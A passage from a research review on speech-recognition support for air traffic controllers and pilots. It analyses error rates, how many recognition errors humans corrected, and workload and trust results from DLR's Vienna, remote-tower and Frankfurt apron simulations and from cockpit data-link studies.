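| Approach clearance and frequency change | 1,367 / 1,372 | 13 / 34 | 12 / 15 | 92% |
| All fields | 6,317 / 6,384 | 380 / 130 | 65 / 68 | |

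By this count, controllers left 445 errors (7.0% of commands) without support and 198 (3.1%) with it. The improvement is smaller than the one from 11% to 4%, but the error rate with support was still less than half the rate without it, and the difference is highly significant.

Part of the reduction in errors comes from how the trial defined manual work. In their normal system, Vienna controllers do not enter transitions and do not have to enter every instruction. Headings and transitions account for 198 of the 380 missing entries without support. If both fields are left out, the error rates are 4.6% without support and 2.9% with it. Ahrenhold and colleagues also regard the complete labels as a benefit, because other controllers and software can use the additional values. For a provider whose controllers enter only altitudes and speeds, the safety gain from fewer errors would be smaller than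 the trial's overall figure.

Errors in the altitude field, which matters most for keeping aircraft apart, fell from 69 without support to 34 with it, or from about one every 12 minutes of simulated traffic to about one every 25.

Speech support did not reduce the number of values that nobody had spoken, which was 65 without support and 68 with it. In manual runs, these values can only come from the controllers, who may have clicked the wrong aircraft or menu line. In supported runs, they can also come from the recogniser. The kinds of error probably differ, because the recogniser left more unspoken waypoints and headings and the controllers left more unspoken speeds. None of the differences in this column is large enough to support a firm conclusion.

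The revision also gives some information about replaced values, the errors that theory predicts will be hardest to spot. For the supported labels, the new rules removed only five of the 73 values listed as unspoken. So at most about five of the 130 entries under "missing or replaced" can have been wrong values, and the rest were missing. This qualifies the conclusion of the 2019 trial. A missing value may be less trouble than a wrong one for a controller who notices it, but in 2022 omissions made up about two-thirds of the errors that remained in the supported labels.

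One field had more missing entries when controllers had automatic support. Clearances for the instrument approach and changes of radio frequency appeared in a fourth line of the label, which was visible only while the controller held the mouse pointer over the label. Controllers who entered these commands by hand had to open the line, and they missed 13. Controllers with support did not have to open it, and 34 entries stayed missing. Ahrenhold and colleagues say they intended this difference when they designed the experiment. The result is the clearest sign in the trial that controllers correct what they can see and are likely to leave a field unchecked if they have to open it.

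### How many errors did the controllers repair?

The trial did not measure checking directly, but the published figures allow an estimate. The software failed to recognise 7.5% of commands correctly, and 4% of label entries were still wrong or missing at the end. If each failure would have left one bad entry, and if bad entries had no other cause, then

share repaired = 1 − (4 / 7.5) ≈ 47%

With the revised figure of 3.1%, the share is 59%. Controllers with support therefore corrected very roughly half of what the software got wrong or left out.

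The two percentages have different bases. The 7.5% covers all spoken commands in all runs, including runs without support and command types that never appear in the label, such as greetings. The 4% covers only commands that belong in a label field, and only in the supported runs. The second assumption is also doubtful, since controllers left 65 unspoken values in the labels without any help from software.

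Using the recognition rates for the individual fields avoids part of the problem. Applied to the 6,384 commands in the supported runs, these rates imply that the software failed on about 520. Since 198 errors remained, about 320 had disappeared, which again suggests a repair rate of around 60%.

However, the controllers changed only 126 values by hand in these runs. Even if all of these changes were repairs, they account for only a quarter of the 520 failures. The other 200 or so failures that disappeared must have done so in another way. Sometimes a controller repeated an instruction because the simulated pilot had not answered, and the software may have recognized it the second time. Some commands repeated a value already in the label. Clicking the reject mark removed a false value but did not count as a change. Other failures concerned details that the label did not show. The published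 totals do not separate these cases, so controllers could have found and corrected anywhere between about a quarter and three-fifths of the failures.

The software alone would not have produced better labels than controllers did by hand, since its failure rate of 7.5% was about the same as the 7.0% error rate of controllers using the mouse. Nearly all of the improvement to 3.1% therefore depended on corrections made, by a person or automatically, after the first recognition. A controller who never looked at the purple values would have saved a great deal of time, but the labels would have had about as many errors as before, in different places.

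After the trial, the researchers removed some obvious bugs and processed the same recordings again. The recognition rate rose to 93.4% and the error rate fell to 1.7%. With perfect transcripts, the part of the software that extracts commands reached 99.3%, so most of the remaining failures came from speech recognition errors.

### Input time and spare capacity

Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*, measured how long the controllers spent on manual input. It took 12,700 seconds in the 14 hours without support, and 405 seconds with support. Without support, the controllers spent a quarter of their time selecting values on the screen, at about 2.4 seconds for each change. With support, they made 126 manual changes, which took about 3.2 seconds each. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Automatic Speech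 Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023), gives 12,800 seconds for manual input in the unsupported runs.

The reduction by a factor of more than 30, which *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024) also highlights, covers only the mouse work. Supported controllers still have to read the values. Helmke and colleagues (2024) allow for this and estimate a saving of more than one third. Applied to the 12,700 seconds, that saving means supported controllers needed at most about 8,500 seconds in total. Up to 8,000 of those went into checking, which is no more than 1.3 seconds per command.

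The benefit is a factor of about one and a half if the controller checks and a factor of 30 if not. Controllers are therefore tempted to save time by not checking, as one would expect from research on complacency, and the temptation is greatest when traffic is heavy.

To measure spare capacity, Ahrenhold and colleagues gave the controllers a second task, a version of the Stroop test, on a touch screen beside the radar display. In this test, a colour word appears in a different colour and the participant picks the colour of the letters. The controllers had a ten-minute window for the task in each run and could start whenever the traffic allowed.

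In heavy traffic, the controllers solved 19.9 items on average without support and 34.2 with it. In medium traffic, the averages were 34.3 and 47.8. Controllers with support and 42 arrivals an hour therefore had about as much spare capacity as controllers without support and 30 arrivals. The difference between working with and without support was significant in both scenarios. It shows that the controllers had attention left over, but not that they would use it to check labels. While they were looking at the touch screen, purple values in the labels could pass the ten-second limit.

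The questionnaire results mostly match the test results. On a scale from one to five, the average workload that controllers reported during heavy traffic fell from 3.26 to 2.87, while in medium traffic it hardly changed. Controllers got better at the simulation during the day, so the researchers separated this practice effect from the effect of speech support. For example, the average rating of effort in medium traffic was 5.50 out of 10 in the first run and 3.42 in the second. The researchers subtracted half of the difference, 1.04, from all first-run ratings and added it to all second-run ratings. The reduction in effort with speech support then grew from 0.58 to 0.93 points and became significant.

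The adjustment is reasonable, but the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an improvement. The overall result on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, has a one-sided p-value of 4.4% and would not be significant in a two-sided test.

One question in the workload questionnaires asked how much effort it took to recognise a mismatch between the available data and the traffic picture. On a seven-point scale, controllers rated this effort 0.42 points higher with support than without over both scenarios, and 0.63 points higher in medium traffic. The evidence is weak, with p-values of about 7% and 8%, and this was only one of 15 questions. But in heavy traffic, most of the other answers favoured the software and this one did not. This is what one would expect if automatic entry removes the work of typing but adds some work of comparing.

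### What the trust scores measured

With support, trust rose by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale across both scenarios. The increase was 1.12 points in heavy traffic and not significant in medium traffic. The researchers suggest that controllers with less traffic had more time to explore the system, while those in heavy traffic had less time to develop doubts. If that is right, the larger increase in heavy traffic is not entirely good news, because those controllers had less opportunity to check the system.

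The score is the average of six questions, and the difference between the two systems varied across them. Controllers found the supported system more useful (by 1.66 points), were more confident in working with it (1.17) and found it easier to understand (0.87). The differences for reliability and accuracy were only 0.17 and 0.21 points and were not significant. Controllers also rated the mouse-only interface as more cumbersome than the supported one, by 1.35 points on a five-point scale, so the increase in trust may come more from relief at not having to click than from a belief that the entries were correct.

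This is mildly reassuring about over-reliance, because controllers who rate a system as useful but not as more accurate have a reason to keep checking it. However, Ahrenhold and colleagues report trust scores only as averages and label errors only as totals, so readers cannot tell whether the controllers who trusted the system most also left the most errors.

In their comments, controllers complained about incorrect entries, especially when the software had picked the wrong callsign. That was also the worst fault in the 2019 ranking. It was much rarer in 2022, when the callsign error rate was 0.5% in the supported runs. At that rate, about 30 of the 6,384 label commands would have had the wrong callsign, or roughly one every 25 minutes.

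### Conditions outside the trial

Helmke and colleagues (2023) conclude that systems that fill radar labels automatically are reliable enough for integration into control rooms. The figures support this for recognition in normal approach traffic. They provide less evidence about what happens when a controller overlooks an error, because the trial could not observe many such cases under controlled conditions.

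The controllers encountered only the mistakes the software happened to make, because the researchers planted none. The word error rate ranged from 0.7% for the best-recognised controller to 8.2% for the worst, so a controller with clear speech may have had very little to correct. If the researchers had planted errors, they could have shown every controller the same false altitude at a comparable moment and measured how many noticed it and how long they took. The published counts do not show how long a wrong value stayed in the label, or whether controllers noticed it before or after the automatic acceptance.

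The traffic was also simpler than in a real approach sector, with only arrivals to a single runway and no departures, crossing aircraft, bad weather or emergencies. In those situations controllers have to change plans quickly and their instructions deviate most from standard phraseology, so speech recognition and human checking could get worse at the same time. Simulation pilots replaced real crews and could see the software's transcript of the controller's call while they listened to it. The controller worked the sector alone, so no colleague relied on labels the controller had failed to check or could spot the mistakes in them.

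Ahrenhold and colleagues argue that safety nets, such as short-term conflict alerts, would prevent a critical event if a wrong value stayed in the label. A conflict alert based on the aircraft's actual movements would still sound. But a warning that an aircraft has left its cleared level uses the level in the label, so an error the controller has overlooked can also make the warning wrong. The trial did not include a situation that tested this.

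They also suggest tracking the controllers' eyes to find out whether they have looked at a new value, and drawing attention to it with a sound or a visual cue if they have not. Eye tracking would also have shown how often a controller read a purple value, found it correct and did nothing, which is the main thing that can't be determined from the mouse clicks.

The trial's most important omission may be long-term use. Each controller worked with speech support for only 70 minutes, plus part of the training run, and in those 70 minutes the software failed on about 43 commands, or one every 100 seconds. Failures that frequent constantly remind controllers to check. After months with a more accurate system, a controller might go through most of an hour without seeing a failure. The trial did not include a more accurate recogniser, so it could not show whether controllers would still check under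 those conditions.

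## Simulator trials in control towers, on aprons and with simulation pilots

DLR and its partners have tried speech support with tower controllers, apron controllers and simulation pilots. The Vienna approach controllers could check recognised values on the radar screen they were already watching. Tower controllers watch runways and apron controllers watch aircraft moving between parking stands and taxiways, so both have to look away from the traffic to check an automatic entry. Simulation pilots, who play the crews in such trials, check entries that software has made from another person's speech.

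### One controller and three airports

In a multiple remote tower, one controller watches several airports on camera pictures instead of through a window. Ten controllers from Lithuania and Austria tested speech support for this job in DLR's simulator in 2022, in a trial included in Helmke and Ohneiser's collection. Three rows of monitors showed airports named Vilnius, Kaunas and Palanga, each with its own radio frequency. The electronic flight strips and a radar display were below the monitors, so the controllers had to look down to read them.

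The software highlighted the aircraft a controller was calling, entered the recognised commands in that aircraft's flight strip and offered corrections. It also accepted entries automatically and passed them to the air traffic control system. In an example from Ohneiser and colleagues, the controller uses one call to clear a cargo flight to its destination by a named departure route, approve its start-up, and give it a transponder code, the air pressure and the runway. The strip shows these items as short text or symbols, such as an engine for a start-up approval. To check them, the controller has to remember half a dozen items, while an approach controller often has only a level or a speed to compare.

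The software made more errors here than in Vienna. In the final runs it recognised 80.7% of commands correctly, got 7.0% wrong and gave no output for the other 12% or so. It had been trained on only 3.6 hours of Lithuanian speech and less than one hour of Austrian speech from this setting. The runs lasted roughly 45 minutes and contained an average of 387 commands. At these rates, a controller would see a wrong output every 100 seconds and a missing one about every minute, although some commands, such as the tower's name at the start of a call, hardly matter for the strip. The software also picked the wrong callsign in 2.2% of calls, or about three times per run.

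After the trial, DLR retrained the software and raised the recognition rate on the same calls to 92.0%. The new training data included these calls, so the rate would probably be lower for new sentences. A recogniser trained only on Vienna approach traffic got 1.3% of the tower commands right. Experience with speech support in one control room is therefore a poor guide to how many errors controllers will have to catch in another, unless the software has been adapted first.

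The controllers also worked on a secondary task, and their results on it showed that speech support reduced workload. Ohneiser and colleagues conclude that even four correct commands out of five free some mental capacity. They also cite a 20% reduction in workload, but that figure comes from work on radar labels and may not apply to towers.

In a tower, the main hope is that less typing will give controllers more time to watch the runway. Checking for wrong entries could use up some of this time, because controllers have to look down at the strips to find them. If they looked down less often, they would see more of the runway but also miss more errors before the software accepted them.

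### Routes and stop signs on the Frankfurt apron

Large airports use ground control systems that track every aircraft, show its taxi route and can warn of dangerous situations. These systems need a record of what the controller has told each pilot, and European rules will soon require many more of these instructions to be entered into them. In STARFiSH, a German research project, DLR connected its speech software to a commercial system of this kind in the training simulator at Frankfurt airport. *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues) reports the main results, and a longer article, *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023), adds the controllers' comments.

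Fourteen apron controllers took part over five days in the summer of 2022. Three worked at a time, each with a simulation pilot who read back the instructions and steered the aircraft. Each run packed 106 aircraft into half an hour, which was the realistic maximum for a full hour in 2019, although the simulation left out towing and some other duties. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- Nobody had speech support, and controllers and simulation pilots entered everything by hand.
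- Only the controllers had it, so the software updated their display.
- Only the simulation pilots had it, so the simulator carried out the recognised commands.
- Both groups had it.

Without support, the controllers were supposed to enter every instruction with the mouse. Frankfurt's controllers did not yet work this way but expected to have to soon. As in Vienna, the trial therefore measured savings against a heavier data-entry load than the controllers had at the time.

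An approach clearance usually appears as a number in the aircraft's label. On the apron, the software instead drew a taxi route on the airport map, placed a stop sign before a taxiway or put a give-way symbol between two aircraft. A wrong route may be easier to see than a wrong digit, because the controller can compare it with the route they expect the aircraft to take. But a route with one wrong taxiway can still look sensible, so the controller has to check all of it to notice the mistake.

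Give-way instructions are harder still. If a controller tells a pilot to give way to an Airbus A320 from the right, the pilot can see which aircraft the controller means. The software has to choose among all A320s that might come from that side, so it can mark the wrong one even when it has recognised every word. The controller then has to check the software's choice of aircraft, which was not part of the spoken instruction.

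The designers of the Frankfurt system first listed every recognised command in a table, but removed it after finding that it distracted the controllers. The final version used the same symbols for automatic and manual entries, and highlighted the aircraft to show that a change came from speech. It also displayed a notice when it recognised no command in a call. In the Vienna trial, a missing value left the label unchanged. The Frankfurt notice gives the controller a reason to look, although it probably would not appear if the software recognised only two of three commands.

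During the runs, the controllers worked with software that recognised 88.7% of commands, got 4.3% wrong and rejected 7.5%. It had no push-to-talk signal to separate the transmissions. The trial's best-known result, a command recognition rate of 91.8%, comes from a later calculation with correctly separated transmissions.

### Corrections that controllers skipped

With speech support, the controllers made 15% as many manual inputs as without it, and the simulation pilots made 40% as many. The following table lists these reductions alongside the later, more favourable recognition rates that Kleinert and colleagues report for the corresponding commands.

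| Instruction | Recognised | Wrong | Missing | Manual inputs left, controllers | Manual inputs left, simulation pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback from the stand | 92.3% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Hold short | 89.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Give way | 69.6% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 18.4% | 53.8% |
| Taxi route | 86.9% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 20.8% | 39.0% |
| Handover to another frequency | 95.7% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 22.1% |

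The software failed on nearly 8% of pushback instructions. If controllers had entered all of these by hand, their manual pushback inputs would have fallen to about 8% of the original number. They fell to 3.5%, so the controllers probably corrected fewer than half of these failures. The same calculation for hold-short instructions gives a similar result. The true share may be even lower, because live recognition was worse than the table shows and controllers working by hand also left out some entries.

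Controllers still made more manual inputs for taxi routes and handovers than the software's failures would require. Correcting a route may take several clicks, and controllers have a practical reason to repair a handover because a colleague needs the flight. These comparisons are rough because the categories of inputs and spoken commands don't match exactly.

Kleinert and colleagues explain why controllers could skip corrections. If the system misses a pushback instruction, the aircraft still leaves the stand a few seconds later, because the pilot heard it. But a simulation pilot who leaves out the same entry holds up the aircraft or sends it the wrong way. This is partly why the simulation pilots had more manual work left. They also had to click on aircraft to get information for their own radio calls, which speech recognition could not do.

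*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* quotes one controller as saying, "If something takes too long, you leave it out." The controller added that an error was harmless if the pilot did the right thing, and that the worst consequence of a wrong recognition was a false alarm. The trial had no such alarms because the researchers had left out warnings of hazardous situations to match the system that Frankfurt controllers knew. In a system with these warnings, an uncorrected route could cause false alarms, as an uncorrected level in a radar label can.

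The four arrangements also affected how controllers could detect recognition errors. When only the controllers had speech support, simulation pilots steered the aircraft according to what they heard, so a wrong route on the controller's map conflicted with the aircraft's movement, as it would in real traffic. When both had support, the same recognition error could put a wrong route on the controller's map and send the aircraft along it. The controller could then detect the error only by remembering the instruction or noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong place.

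The controllers recognised that the arrangement was artificial. One pointed out that the simulator carried out commands exactly as recognised, including the errors, which a real pilot would not do. In real traffic such errors would be less dangerous, but they might stay on the display for longer.

The comments also differ on how much effort checking takes. One controller said that because the recogniser still made mistakes, "you have to check if everything is correct whenever you are spoken to", which left less freedom in timing. The software processed only the controllers' own speech, so the remark probably refers to checks made after a radio exchange. This controller had also come to expect the highlight on the aircraft and wondered what had gone wrong when it did not appear.

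Another controller said, "You could always see if there were errors or not." Both remarks can be right, because an error may be obvious on the map but the controller still has to look before the next call. The second remark is weaker evidence, however, because a controller who overlooked an error would not know about it. Another comment was that the delay was acceptable because the indication arrived during the readback at the latest, but the controller also has to listen to the pilot then.

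Workload results favoured speech support overall but varied by position. In a ten-minute colour-word test like the one used in Vienna, controllers at the busy Center position solved an average of 51.1 items with speech support and 32.8 without. At the quieter West position, the figures were 113.6 and 89.5. At the East position, the average fell from 56.5 to 53.0 with speech support, but not significantly. Ratings of mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 20, improved at all three positions, but clearly significantly only at Center, where the average fell from 14.4 to 12.4.

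The overall workload index fell from 9.7 to 7.5, but this figure needs some caution because it appears to include a question about the controllers' own performance. The researchers later dropped the question after concluding that some controllers had misread its scale. They considered eye tracking but chose the colour-word test because it was much simpler to run, so the trial did not measure where the controllers looked.

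Confidence in the speech support was high, averaging 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The controllers rated its usefulness 5.1, its accuracy 4.3 and its robustness 4.2. Like the Vienna controllers, they valued the system more for the work it saved than for its accuracy. In post-run questionnaires, they also described themselves as more flexible with speech support. Even under high workload, they were more likely to give an aircraft a route suited to the situation instead of a standard one. The effort of entering an instruction had therefore influenced what controllers told the pilots. This flexibility is a benefit, but individual routes are harder than standard ones for the software to recognise and for the controller to check.

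### Simulation pilots as checkers

DLR also studied speech support for its simulation pilots in three series of experiments between August 2023 and April 2024. Eighteen controllers guided en-route traffic, mainly in the Celle sector in Germany. A comparable experiment with very heavy traffic had needed four simulation pilots for one controller. DLR wanted to know whether two people with only a few hours of training could manage if software entered the instructions for them.

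In the display Helmke and colleagues describe, a white frame marks the flight strip as soon as the software recognises the callsign, and the recognised command appears on the strip. The simulation pilot can click a green mark to accept everything for that aircraft, a red cross to reject everything or a yellow button to change a value. The recognised words of the last five calls appear below the strips. The software does not accept commands automatically, so a wrong value can reach the simulated aircraft only if the pilot sends it.

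In April 2024, the software supplied 85.1% of the required commands correctly. It made 283 errors, including wrong values, missing commands and extra commands that nobody had given. The simulation pilots dealt with at least 206 of these errors (73%) by changing a value, entering a missing command or ignoring an extra one. The other 77 were still uncorrected after 30 seconds, or 60 seconds if the software had produced no output, though the pilots may have corrected some of them later. These 77 errors amount to about 4% of the commands the aircraft should have received, or one or two per run.

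The most serious of these errors were 23 missing flight levels. In most cases the software had shown no level and the pilot did not enter one, so the aircraft did not receive its instruction to climb or descend. In a minority of cases, the pilot ignored the level because the aircraft had already reached it. There were also five wrong flight levels, such as 290 instead of 390. As in Vienna, omissions outnumbered wrong values. A pilot who controls several aircraft can learn little from an empty entry field, because it looks the same whether the software has missed a command or the controller hasn't given one.

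Waypoints, the named points along a route, caused more trouble. The software was trained on speech from Vienna, not on the local names. Improvements raised the recognition rate for instructions to fly direct to a waypoint from 18.0% in 2023 to 40.9% in April 2024, but the error rate also rose, from 8.2% to 19.3%. The pilots often could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, because they did not know the airspace and could not make out names such as "ekern" or "mobsa" on the radio. According to Helmke and colleagues, they often ignored these instructions.

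The transcripts of the last calls were useful even when the software failed to extract a command. In one example, the controller said "climb flight level to three eight zero", but the software wrote "two" instead of "to" and rejected the command because the level made no sense. A pilot who sees the words can still work out the intended level. Helmke and colleagues report that the transcripts avoided some requests to repeat a call.

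Helmke and colleagues do not think the pilots trusted the software too much, though this is harder to judge. In March 2024, a wrong setting spoiled the sound recordings, and the software recognised only about half of the commands. The pilots knew it was unreliable, yet about 9% of commands were wrong, compared with 4% in April. The researchers argue that if excessive trust had caused the errors, there should have been fewer in March.

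But the software also failed much more often in March, so the pilots had many more errors to correct. In April, they left 27% of the software's errors uncorrected. In March, the final error rate was 9%. If the software failed on half of the commands that month, the pilots left only 18% of its errors uncorrected, which would fit the idea that people check more when failures are frequent. If it failed on only a third, because some recognition errors do not matter to the simulator, they again left 27% uncorrected. The comparison therefore does not rule out excessive trust. The trial also included no run without speech support, so nobody knows how many errors two simulation pilots would have made on their own.

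Two simulation pilots were enough for all 107 runs, though in many of these the controllers used data link and spoke little. Other developers want to replace simulation pilots completely. *ASTRA* (2026), a training simulator from the Republic of Singapore Air Force, transcribes the trainee's speech and generates the replies itself. Its word error rate is 23.45%, higher than that of DLR's recogniser even with the spoiled recordings. With this design, only the trainee can notice when the simulator has misunderstood an instruction.

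### Speakers and listeners

Controllers check an entry against what they meant to say, while simulation pilots check it against what they heard. Only the controller can therefore notice a slip of the tongue in the transcript, but both can catch a software error, such as flight level 320 written when the controller said 330. In theory, controllers should be the better checkers because they know the correct value without having to understand a noisy radio call or an unfamiliar name.

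In the trials, the listeners seem to have done at least as well. The simulation pilots of April 2024 dealt with 73% of the software's errors. The Vienna controllers corrected between a quarter and three-fifths, and the Frankfurt controllers corrected fewer than half of the missed pushbacks. These figures do not measure the effect of listening alone, because the simulation pilots had to click before a command took effect, while the controllers could carry on without responding. An uncorrected error also left a simulated aircraft without its instruction, whereas one on a controller's display often had no visible consequence.

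The Frankfurt trial comes closest to a direct comparison of controllers and simulation pilots, because both received output from the same recogniser for the same calls. The controllers knew what they had said and still skipped corrections that the simulation pilots had to make. This suggests that whether people correct an entry depends less on knowing what was said than on needing the entry to be right. Controllers would need correct entries more in a working control room, where colleagues or warning functions would depend on them.

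The two roles also differ in the few seconds when an entry appears, because the controller should be listening to the readback while the pilot has to speak it. The controller can still catch a wrong value that a pilot reads back, but if the controller misses one on the display, nothing is said about it and no one else on the frequency can help. Real crews should be better placed than simulation pilots to spot a wrong entry, since they fly one aircraft instead of six or more and know the waypoints on their route. But a transcript also gives them one more thing to read while flying.

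## Cockpit experiments with written copies of spoken instructions

Crews, like simulation pilots, can compare a transcript only with what they heard. Most experiments on written instructions in the cockpit come from research on data link, where the text is the clearance itself. A University of Central Florida dissertation came closer to automatic transcription because its display was designed as a copy of a radio call.

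### A copy without errors

Kratchounova (2012), in *The Utility Of Verbal Display Redundancy In Managing Pilot's Cognitive Load*, tested 34 pilots at a desktop flight simulator. Half had 100 to 250 flying hours and half had more than 500. Each pilot heard 20 departure and arrival clearances, ten simpler and ten more complex. A small window in the simulated cockpit showed the text of half the clearances and stayed blank for the rest.

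The text appeared all at once, in the shorthand pilots write on a notepad, with arrows for "climb" and "descend" and short codes for waypoints. Kratchounova assumed that transcription was 100% accurate, so the text contained no errors. She left the effects of lower accuracy and of pilots' trust in the technology to future research.

The clearances were long, and one had 15 items, including a route, a runway, a heading, two altitudes and the weather at the destination. After each clearance, the pilots counted backwards aloud in threes for 20 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing what they had heard. If there was text, it appeared three seconds after they stopped. They then read back the whole clearance, using the text or their own notes, and could not ask to hear it again.

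The pilots read back 66.8% of the content correctly without the text and 87.5% with it. The score gave altitudes and routes more weight than radio frequencies. The gain was about 20 percentage points for both simple and complex clearances. Kratchounova had expected less experienced pilots to benefit more, but found no significant difference between the two groups.

The text also reduced the pilots' average workload rating from 56.1 to 45.4 out of 100. Most of the six parts of the rating improved, but the largest change was in how well the pilots thought they had done. On a scale from perfect to failure, where lower is better, their average fell from 55.9 to 34.3, while mental demand fell only from 58.1 to 52.7. The pilots' greater confidence was justified because the text was correct, but a transcript with a wrong altitude might make them just as confident.

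Lower workload explained only a small part of the improvement in accuracy. When Kratchounova held the workload rating constant in her statistical model, the text still accounted for about 17 of the 20 points. The pilots probably did better mainly because they could read the answer. However, they rated their workload after each readback, so the rating may partly reflect how well they thought the readback had gone.

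The counting task probably makes the text look more useful than it would be for an ordinary instruction. A pilot told to descend to 4,000 feet normally repeats the instruction at once, without first doing 20 seconds of arithmetic. If a transcript took three seconds to appear, the pilot would often have started the readback by then. The crew could still use the text to check what the pilot had said or to recall the altitude later, but it would appear too late to help with the readback.

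Even with a perfect copy in front of them, the pilots got about one-eighth of the weighted content wrong or left it out. Kratchounova suggests that the shorthand was partly responsible. Almost all the pilots had trouble with the sign "<", which stood for "after", and they had learned different personal shorthands from their instructors. Misreading is therefore a further source of error, and recognition rates do not measure it.

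According to Kratchounova, many experts thought that each cockpit would need its own acoustic model to raise recognition accuracy above 95%. Even if each item had a 95% chance of being recognized correctly, and the errors were independent, more than half of 15-item clearances would contain at least one error, as would about one in ten two-item instructions.

### Text, voice or both

In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance* (2003), Helleberg and Wickens studied how written instructions affect flying and the search for other aircraft. Fifteen flight instructors flew a simulated single-engine aircraft alone in clear weather. At each waypoint they received an instruction with two to six values, such as a heading, an altitude and a radio frequency. They had to read it back, follow it and call out any aircraft they saw outside.

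The pilots received instructions as text, as synthetic speech or as both at once. With speech alone, they could take notes on a clipboard. One extra flight with speech and no clipboard showed how much they could remember. The table below gives the results.

| Format | Share of the message read back wrongly | Average time to spot traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, no notes | 20% | 36 seconds |
| Speech, with notes | 10% | 38 seconds |
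| Speech and text | 4% | 34 seconds |
| Text only | 3% | 30 seconds |

Taking notes halved readback errors, and text cut the remaining errors by more than half. Text did not keep pilots' eyes inside the cockpit longer than speech alone did, because pilots who only heard an instruction had to write it down. They looked at the clipboard about 14% of the time, compared with about 11% for the text display. Looks at the clipboard averaged 2.1 seconds, and looks at the text averaged 1.3 seconds. With speech alone, pilots also looked outside less (19% of the time, compared with 22% with the two text formats).

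Pilots also flew most accurately with text alone, keeping closer to their assigned heading and altitude than with speech alone or with both formats. With both formats, they held heading and airspeed only marginally better than with speech alone. Helleberg and Wickens had thought the combination might have the advantages of both formats, since pilots could listen while looking outside and glance at the text when they forgot something. They suggest that speech interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, while pilots can read text when they are ready. The pilots may also have read the text every time because they did not trust their memory. They had practised with text and with speech before the experiment, but not with the combination.

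The text-only condition had the best results in the experiment, but it does not apply to a crew with a transcript, because the controller's call still interrupts them by radio. The relevant comparison is between speech with notes and speech with text. With text, readback errors fell from 10% to 4%, traffic spotting improved modestly and flying changed little.

Written instructions also helped pilots' memory in other experiments, but results for text without speech were mixed. *Evaluating Voice and Data Link Air Traffic Control Communications for General Aviation* (Welsh and DeMik, 2007) reports that 26 instrument-rated pilots made significantly fewer errors in recalling and carrying out instructions with data link than with voice. But in a 2008 simulation by Lancaster and Casali, pilots using text alone spent more time looking down and more often rated their workload as high or dangerous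 than pilots who had speech, with or without text.

Better synthetic speech may explain part of the disagreement. *Investigating Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Modality Simulated Data Link* tested two synthetic voices on ten listeners in loud cockpit noise and found one significantly easier to understand at every noise level. A pilot who hears the speech clearly needs the text less. Real radio calls vary much more in clarity, depending on the controller's accent, speaking rate and signal quality, so a transcript is probably more useful for some calls than others.

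### Adding speech to text messages

The United States Department of Transportation studied the reverse, adding synthetic speech to text to see whether it would reduce the time pilots spend looking down at data link messages. Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*, tested 32 pilots with commercial licences in a training simulator for the Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. The pilots were native English speakers aged 19 to 28.

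Each pilot flew two 30-minute flights alone and by hand around Daytona Beach, Florida. After a chime, instructions appeared on a touch-screen tablet strapped to the pilot's leg, and the pilot answered by pressing a button. On one flight, a synthetic voice also read each of the 14 messages aloud. Two cameras recorded where the pilots were looking.

With speech, the pilots spent less time looking at the tablet and tended to rate the communication workload as lower. They found the voice helpful and not distracting. It may also have kept some of them from climbing too early when a message told them to climb only after passing a radio beacon. The researchers also included radio calls between controllers and aircraft with similar callsigns, such as 354 Echo Romeo when the participant was 345 Echo Romeo. They feared that pilots who were used to hearing their instructions would be more likely to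 answer a call meant for someone else, but found no increase in such errors.

*NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with 16 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, this time during en-route flight. Synthetic speech again reduced the time pilots spent looking down. Radio calls from other aircraft could compete with the synthetic voice, but crews did not take longer to open or acknowledge messages during those calls. Most pilots found the system easy to use and helpful, but pilots from major airlines were less enthusiastic.

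A crew with a radio transcript is in some ways like the pilots who had both text and speech, because it hears the words and can look at the text later. These two studies suggest that a transcript does not have to keep the crew's eyes down for long. But the pilots in the studies had no reason to compare the text with the voice, because the synthetic voice read out the text. A crew that checks a transcript against its memory of a call has to look down every time, and probably for longer.

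### When the controller's voice and the text disagreed

In one part of the Cessna study, the text and a live voice gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Lennertz and colleagues tested this because a data link message can take time to arrive or to be read. A controller may send an instruction by data link, change the plan and cancel it by radio, unaware that the message has not yet appeared in the cockpit. The pilot then hears the cancellation before receiving the cancelled instruction.

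The test took place in four steps:

1. With the aircraft at 3,000 feet, the pilot heard a recording of a controller who cancelled an instruction to descend.
2. Thirty seconds later, the tablet chimed and showed the message "Descend and maintain 2,000".
3. The pilot should have refused the message by pressing the button marked "UNABLE" and stayed at 3,000 feet.
4. If the pilot accepted the message, a controller stepped in by radio and told the pilot to disregard it.

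Sixteen pilots received the cancelled message as text only, and the other 16 received it as text with synthetic speech. The researchers suspected that adding speech might be worse, because a pilot who heard a controller cancel the descent and then heard another voice order it could mistake the second message for a new instruction.

The pilots who received both text and synthetic speech were not measurably more likely to ignore the controller's live cancellation than those who received only text. This is reassuring for designers who want messages read aloud.

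This is limited reassurance, though, because each pilot faced the situation only once and each group had only 16 pilots. If no pilots in one group had obeyed the cancelled message, at least five in the other would have had to obey it for a standard test (Fisher's exact test) to show a significant difference. The experiment could have missed a smaller effect that would still matter in daily traffic. Both displays also showed the cancelled text, so the experiment did not measure how often pilots would make the same mistake with only the radio.

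The test resembles what can happen when transcription software is slow or fails to recognise an amended instruction. The display may still show the old value after the controller has given a new one by voice. Pilots would then also have to follow the spoken instruction rather than text that seems more recent or more official.

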